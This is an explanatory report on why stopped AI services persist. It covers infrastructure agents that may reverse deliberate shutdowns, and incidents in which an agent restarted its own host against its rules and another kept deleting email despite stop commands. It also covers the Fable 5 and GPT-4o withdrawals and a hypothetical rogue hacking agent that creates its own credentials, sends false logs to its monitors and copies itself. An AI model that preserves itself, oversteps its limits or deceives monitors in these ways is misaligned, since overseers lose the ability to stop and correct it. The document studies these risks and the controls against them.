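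Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, doubts that agents can estimate q well. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), he argues that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's change was intentional, so two agents may keep reversing each other's work. The article is an opinion piece, and its main example is invented. But the hypothetical agent has the same difficulty with the engineer's change, because a replica count of zero looks the same whether the engineer meant it or mistyped it.

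### Two agents that restore the same service

The agent in the example is an availability agent, which restores every stopped service. A migration agent moving customer records to a new database restores the model service because the backup model is too weak to finish the job. Both agents restore the model service if the engineer stops it during the migration, but they behave differently in other cases.

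| What the engineer does | Availability agent | Migration agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the payroll service | restores it | leaves it stopped |
| Stops the model service during the migration | restores it | restores it |
| Stops the model service during the migration, but supplies an equally good model | restores it | leaves it stopped |
| Stops the model service after the migration | restores it | leaves it stopped |

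Only the migration agent shows motivated self-preservation. It restores its host because it needs to keep running to finish its task, as the instrumental argument predicts. The availability agent would restore the service even if its own model ran elsewhere.

The availability agent may still be just as hard to stop. The migration agent has no reason to interfere once it has moved the records, but an instruction to maintain availability has no end date. Both agents can also look for another route if the first one fails, which a controller can't do. If a GitOps tool kept resetting the replica count to zero, an agent with access to the repository could commit a count of three, which the tool would then enforce.

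The distinction between the two agents can also become less clear. An availability agent may work out that it can't repair other services well while its host is down. It then has a second reason to restore the host, which is to preserve itself so that it can do its task. An instruction that never mentions the agent could therefore produce motivated self-preservation in an agent capable enough to notice what it depends on.

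### Has an operations agent reversed a deliberate stop?

A limited search found no documented case. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company might record such a reversal as an ordinary configuration mistake or not publish it. However, few of the published systems had the authority to do it, and AWS's agent has been able to make changes only since August.

*How I took myself offline* (moto-westai, 2026) describes the closest incident in the voice of Moto, an agent that manages infrastructure for a company called West AI Labs. Moto runs on a program called the gateway, which its rules allowed only a person to restart. At 2:01 one morning in March, during an unattended session, Moto restarted it anyway.

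Half an hour later, a nightly update installed new code but lacked permission to restart the gateway, which kept running the old code. At 10:18 a new gateway process started, treated the old one as a stale duplicate and killed it. The operating system's service manager restarted the killed process, which then killed the other one, and the cycle repeated. The gateway restarted about 60 times in 31 minutes before a person noticed.

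Moto broke a rule about restarts, but nobody had tried to shut it down. The post calls the 2:01 restart "the first domino", although its timeline suggests the failed update mattered more. The loop that followed came from two fixed programs that each worked as designed, so it needed no motive. Moto explained that the restart had seemed harmless, but that may not be the real reason for it.

Another incident shows how a controller can enforce an agent's mistake. *How I took down prod*, by blendedlabs, describes an agent that committed a change it didn't understand to a repository managed by Flux. Flux applied the change before the engineers "finished saying 'wait'". They recovered in ten minutes by reverting the commit. If the agent had committed a replica count of three for a service that someone had just stopped, Flux would have enforced that count too.

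Agents can also fail to stop in the first place. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an alignment director at Meta whose agent, running on the personal-agent software OpenClaw, began deleting her email. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. The agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she got to her computer and ended the process. Ending the process worked, so the stop commands failed, but the agent did not reverse a stop.

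### Recording that a stop is intended

The engineer in the hypothetical could have left a record that the agent checks before it acts. Azure SRE Agent checks each resource for locks and can't modify a resource with a read-only lock, whatever permissions the agent has. Thread, a software vendor, gives its agent written instructions for restarting services. The agent must do nothing while maintenance mode is active and must treat deliberately stopped services separately. It may try only one restart per session before passing the problem to a person.

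The drawback is that an engineer who stops a service in an emergency has to remember to mark it. If nobody clears the mark later, the agent will ignore a real outage. A read-only lock also blocks repairs that the engineer would have wanted.

A record also works only if the agent gives it weight. In the formula, the record raises q, but an agent with R at zero would still restore the service if it thought the record had a 1% chance of being out of date. Its instructions must therefore give a recorded stop priority over availability. Lu adds that agents must not be able to modify such records or the shutdown controls, since otherwise an agent could clear the mark.

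### Excluding the agent's own host

Administrators could instead deny the agent write access to its own pod and the model service. This works even if nobody marks a shutdown as deliberate and the agent mistakes it for a failure. Cloud Native Now's *Self-Healing Kubernetes Gets Real—and Risky* (2026) recommends such limits, enforced by the infrastructure rather than the agent's prompt.

West AI Labs responded to Moto's restart with a "hard rule" that Moto must not restart itself in unattended sessions, but the post doesn't mention removing its ability to do so. Another of the company's fixes lets the nightly update restart services with administrator rights. If Moto uses the same account as the update, it may have more power to restart itself than before.

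The exclusion also has to cover indirect routes. An agent that can't edit the Deployment may still be able to edit the Deployment's source repository or change its own permissions. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent can assign roles if its identity allows it. AWS's agent refuses to change the boundaries on its permissions. It also refuses to hand a role to another service, which could widen its powers indirectly.

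The main drawback is that the agent can't repair its own host. The kubelet would still restart crashed containers, but a faulty release would stay in place until a person fixed it, perhaps during an outage when the company badly needs the agent. In the hypothetical, the agent would also be unable to repair the chatbot, which uses the same model service. To avoid that, the company could run a separate model service for the agent, which would need four more GPUs for each replica of a model as large as the chatbot's.

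A second agent could look after the first one's host, but the second agent might then reverse a deliberate stop. For services that must continue, Lu proposes that a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. This removes the reason to bring the old agent back, but the company has to keep a replacement ready.

### Requiring approval for restarts

Requiring approval for every restart on a large cluster would be impractical. On the NVIDIA cluster that Saereesthitipitak and colleagues studied, it would have meant about 46 requests a day. It makes more sense to let the kubelets restart crashed containers without approval and require it only for the agent's own restarts and its changes to the desired state. These carry more risk, and Google's *AI in SRE* warns that an agent's mistakes in production can spread faster and further than a person's.

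Even this limited approval slows recovery, because an agent that finds a fault at 3 a.m. has to wait until someone wakes up and reads its proposal. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users think such waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

Approval also protects a deliberate stop only if the approver knows it was deliberate. An on-call engineer who is told that the model service is down and asked whether to restore three replicas would probably say yes. However, *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a read-only agent for Kubernetes, provides some evidence that engineers don't approve everything automatically. They relied on the agent's diagnoses but systematically questioned its fixes. The approval request would be more useful if it showed which account had set the replica count to zero, and when.

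Companies can reduce the number of approval requests by approving small changes in advance. Cloud Native Now gives the example of letting an agent adjust a resource limit by up to 30%. If the same rule applied to replica counts, the agent could not restart a service that someone had deliberately scaled to zero, because 30% of zero is zero. It would also need help to restart a service scaled to zero by accident.

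AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December, replaces some approvals with rules that customers write in advance, and uses mathematical proofs to verify that an agent can't break those rules. A customer could presumably forbid an agent from raising any replica count from zero. The proof would cover only the rule as written, so the agent might still be able to bring the model back by creating a new Deployment under another name.

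## How much of the resistance to removal comes from people and organisations?

Controllers restore a service only while a stored record still specifies it, and a person with the right permissions can delete that record. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported any trouble turning off the models it has withdrawn. The pressure to bring those models back came from customers, other companies and sometimes the government that had ordered the shutdown. A service is harder to remove when its owner can't or won't stop it.

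### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

Two days later, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary, concerned that people could jailbreak the models (get round their safeguards). Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

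At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline for all customers by the next afternoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

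Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Anthropic said it was already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams had particular reason to complain. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos. Many were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers could make full use of such models, and that the restriction shortened that time.

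On the Sunday, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the ban. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Anthropic sent senior staff, including its co-founder Tom Brown, to negotiate. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

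Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for approved US organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

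Anthropic runs its models on Kubernetes, but there is no report of either model coming back before the government allowed it. Anthropic appears to have faced less technical resistance than an engineer who kills a chatbot's process, because it could act at whatever level of the system it needed to.

The episode is weaker evidence about permanent removal. Anthropic kept the weights and hasn't described how it suspended access. It may have deleted the Deployments or just rejected customers' requests while the pods kept running. Everyone involved also expected the models to return once Anthropic had met the government's conditions. Nobody knows how customers or the company would have behaved if the government had wanted the models removed permanently.

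### GPT-4o and an internal prototype

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to another model, especially for coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

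OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. The company announced it two weeks ahead and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure probably understates attachment among those who had asked for the model, since OpenAI had brought it back for paying customers and most ChatGPT users don't pay.

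OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that even then, GPT-4o would remain available through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own products. Part of GPT-4o's character also carried over to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI used the complaints about its loss to shape their personalities.

A third model, an unreleased prototype, had no customers. OpenAI used it in the security test that led to the Hugging Face attack. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the prototype, and that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI did not say that it had destroyed the weights, so someone with the encryption key could presumably run the model again.

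| | Who decided to stop it | Who wanted it back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | paying customers | returned within 24 hours |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | a small share of users | left ChatGPT, stayed available to developers |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | customers, Anthropic and US officials | returned to the public on 1 July |
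| OpenAI's prototype, July 2026 | OpenAI | no known public campaign | deactivated and encrypted |

These cases fit the idea that a model is harder to withdraw when more people rely on it, but they are too few to prove it and they differ in other ways. OpenAI locked away the prototype while dealing with a serious security incident, and might have done the same to a model with customers. It was also still investigating the attack, which would have been a good reason to keep the weights.

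### Dependence

People depend on a service if losing it would cost them something. Suppose that N people use a service and that doing without it would cost each of them c on average, in money, time or distress. Removing it then costs them

N × c

in total. The owner may not care about all of this cost, but unhappy customers can cancel their subscriptions, and an important customer can call a minister.

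A company that wants to retire a service can reduce N by moving people to another one, or reduce c by improving the replacement. OpenAI justified its second attempt to retire GPT-4o by saying that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that newer models had some of the qualities people had missed. It had done neither before it first withdrew the model in August 2025.

Dependence can be reasonable. A hospital that uses an AI service to read scans may be right to object when someone turns it off, and the harm from the interruption may be greater than the risk that prompted it. The hospital would object just the same if the service used an ordinary database instead of a language model. The service doesn't need to influence anyone for this to happen, although one that people find warm and agreeable will probably have more defenders.

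Customers complain about outages, so companies pay for spare replicas, copies in other regions and backup generators. Engineers install these safeguards to keep a service running through accidents, but the safeguards can also keep it running when an outsider tries to cut it off.

### Neglect

A service can also persist because nobody thinks about it. Suppose an engineer builds an internal tool that summarises customer complaints, then leaves the company. The team that read the summaries moves to another product. The tool's Deployment has no end date, so the controllers keep replacing its pods, and its GPUs account for only a small part of a large bill.

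A colleague who finds the tool a year later may still hesitate to delete it. If another team depends on it, that team will complain within hours and everyone will know who caused the problem, whereas leaving an unused tool running does the colleague no harm. Each person who finds the tool can therefore sensibly leave it running, while the company wastes money and has one more service that nobody is watching.

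Engineers sometimes find out whether anyone still needs a service by turning it off and waiting for complaints. They have to keep its description in the meantime so that they can restore it. They also have to wait long enough, because a tool that prepares an annual report could go unmissed for eleven months.

Surveying companies is a poor way to find out how many AI services survive in this way, because owners won't report services they have forgotten. Spending records and cluster inventories are better evidence, though they can miss a service that an agent started under someone else's account.

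### Disagreement over who may decide

People can also agree that someone should be able to stop a service but disagree about who. A company's security team may want a chatbot offline while the sales team points to a contract that promises customers it will be available. Until someone settles the dispute, the controllers keep the chatbot running, because no one has changed the desired state.

In June the argument was between a company and a government. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It thought this order met neither condition. In its own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release of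 Fable 5. An administration official replied that the company had known a jailbreak was possible but released the model anyway. Another source said Anthropic had at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem, but a source close to the company denied this.

This disagreement did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before arguing, but it may have affected how long the models stayed off. If Anthropic had gone to court before complying, the models could have kept running during the dispute, even with no technical obstacle to stopping them.

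The way the government acted may also make later disputes more likely. A few days after the order, a cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government that AI companies might become less willing to volunteer their models for government testing if the results could lead to such a drastic step, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute predicted that companies would spend their effort on pleasing regulators. Anthropic in fact responded by offering the government earlier access to its models and dedicated staff to help test them.

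### Services that are hard to remove accumulate

Easily removed services tend to disappear, so the ones that remain will mostly be hard to remove. Suppose a company has 100 AI services. Half are easy to retire, and each of these has a 50% chance of removal in any year. The other half have many dependants or no clear owner, and their chance is 5%. After t years the expected number left is

50 × 0.5^t + 50 × 0.95^t.

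After five years, about 2 of the services that are easy to remove and 39 of those that are hard to remove remain. The hard ones have risen from 50% of the total to about 96%, although no individual service has become harder to remove.

The same thing happens if the company keeps launching new services. If it launches ten easy ones and ten hard ones each year, the numbers eventually settle where removals balance launches, at 10 / 0.5 = 20 easy services and 10 / 0.05 = 200 hard ones. The company usually removes the easy services, which are half of those it launches, within a year or two. But a visitor who inspected its clusters after the numbers had settled might conclude that AI services have a strong tendency to entrench themselves.

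These removal rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact rates, as long as some services are consistently harder to remove than others. Because of this effect, a service's age is little evidence of whether anything in the service itself is trying to keep it running.

Selection can have a larger effect if people copy what survives. When OpenAI gave later models more of the warmth that customers had liked in GPT-4o, it passed on a quality that had helped to keep GPT-4o available. If companies do this repeatedly, later models could become harder to withdraw even if neither the companies nor the models aim for that result. This resembles evolution, except that designers choose which qualities to copy and could leave this one out.

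### Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described persistence on a much larger scale in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A process is agent-agnostic if it matters little which people, companies or machines carry out each part, and robust if it continues when some of them drop out.

Critch's main example is an imagined "production web". Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade increasingly with other automated companies. Their combined activity eventually uses up resources that people need to live. A company that refuses to take part loses business to those that do, so stopping any one company or AI system changes little. Each is replaceable, as a pod is in a cluster, but competition replaces it and no record specifies what the result should be.

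Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected in a discussion of the essay that such an outcome would also require the AI systems to fail their owners. If each system served its owners' interests, it could warn them where events were heading and help them negotiate a way to stop. Critch worries that competition might leave people little room to act on such warnings. The two researchers disagree partly about whether well-behaved AI would make it easy enough for rivals to agree.

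The events of June offer a little support to each of them. Security teams that lost Fable 5 could use other models, several of which could find the same flaws, so the use of AI to search for vulnerabilities did not depend on any one model. But one order took Anthropic's two best models offline, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the same administration, according to Wingrove and Metz. Within two weeks, a small number of identifiable officials changed what two competing companies did. Some processes may look unstoppable mainly because nobody with authority has tried to stop them.

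### When the owner can't or won't stop a system

The company that runs a service decides on an owner-approved shutdown, while an authority decides on a compelled one. The June shutdown was compelled, but Anthropic still carried it out with its own staff and permissions. An authority has a much harder task if the company refuses or has lost control of the system.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined that situation in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, written for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They arranged the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in six steps, from the most precise to the crudest.

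| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the activity | developer, or company using the system | the system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | developer, cloud provider | it has accounts or credentials that no person knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies are running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
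| 4. Shut down the facility | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force disconnection from the internet | network companies, data-centre operator | many firms have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the electricity from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

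The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Unwillingness and slow agreement are human failures, but a capable AI system could help cause them by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people in charge. Attributing the resistance to people alone would then be misleading.

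In one hypothetical case, a firm licenses the weights of an advanced model and adapts them for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in rented space at a shared data centre. The original developer can limit what the firm sells, but has no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new credentials for itself under the firm's account. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees, and it sends the firm false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

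If US officials wanted to stop this agent by cutting its electricity, they would first have to find it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the agent could be running at any of many fairly small sites. Even then, backup power might keep the site going, as it did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. The law is also an obstacle to cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

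If private firms won't act voluntarily, the researchers think the realistic route is for officials to ask a court to order the data centre to act. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules for the power grid don't provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site. Getting a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

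This finding concerns lawful powers in the United States. The researchers accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, and they deliberately chose a less extreme danger. They also recognise that an agent would probably survive a power cut anyway if it could move to new machines faster than anyone could detect it.

The June order is consistent with them, even though it led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day. It worked through Anthropic's cooperation, at the third step of the ladder. The order regulated who could use the models rather than whether they could run, so Anthropic could have kept serving American customers if it had been able to verify nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The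 government used a fast legal tool it already had, but that tool would do little against an agent whose operator had lost control of it.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is an example of using the courts. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks a court to issue binding orders against OpenAI. It alleges that the attack, in July, lasted about two and a half days. The state filed the complaint in November. Judges can grant temporary orders much sooner, and this case concerns OpenAI's safety practices, so the delay doesn't show how fast a court could act in an emergency. Even so, a judge would need evidence of what the system was doing and the name of someone to receive the order.

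AI companies are trying to make the earlier steps faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful system runs on many computers, so turning off one server isn't enough. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that checks other models' written reasoning. An automatic shutdown wouldn't have to wait for people to agree. But the monitor could still fail at the first step of the ladder, where the system hides its activity. If it stopped useful services by mistake too often, customers would press the company to make it less sensitive.

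### Released weights

None of these measures can recall a model whose weights are public. The Commerce Department could address its order to Anthropic because Anthropic controlled Fable 5's weights. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The company can later take down the download page and stop supporting the model, but it can't delete other people's copies.

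A government could still forbid large cloud companies to host the model, which would make it less convenient to use. But the government would have to find private copies one at a time, and many might be in other countries. For these models, the most important decision is whether to release them, since the developer can't reverse a release.

A model with public weights persists because many people hold copies, and it needs neither a controller nor a motive of its own. Publishing the weights doesn't make a particular service that uses them harder to remove. Deleting a chatbot built on the model removes that chatbot, even though thousands of other people could build a similar one.

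### What the law requires

The clearest legal requirement that people be able to stop AI systems is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but it usually would be if a company used it to rank job applicants.

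The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate, bring it to a halt in a safe state using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to override or reverse its output.

The words "in a safe state" matter for systems that control equipment, because cutting the power to an AI system operating a valve could leave the valve in a dangerous position. Article 14 does not specify how long the system must stay stopped. If the button only ended a process, the kubelet would restart it, usually at once. Such a restart would hardly fit the rule's purpose, so the button should also change the desired state.

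Companies don't have to comply with this duty yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards that providers can follow.

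Article 14 mainly helps with owner-approved shutdown, because the people who can stop the system work for the organisation that uses it. Other parts of the Act, as adopted in 2024, cover compelled withdrawal. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a high-risk system that they find dangerous and in breach of the rules. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers depend on a company being able to comply, so they don't solve the problem of an agent whose operator has lost control, or of weights that are already public.

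The United States has no comparable federal requirement. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Colgan and colleagues find that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A law could give an official clear authority over a dangerous model but no way to find the machines it runs on or turn off their backup power.
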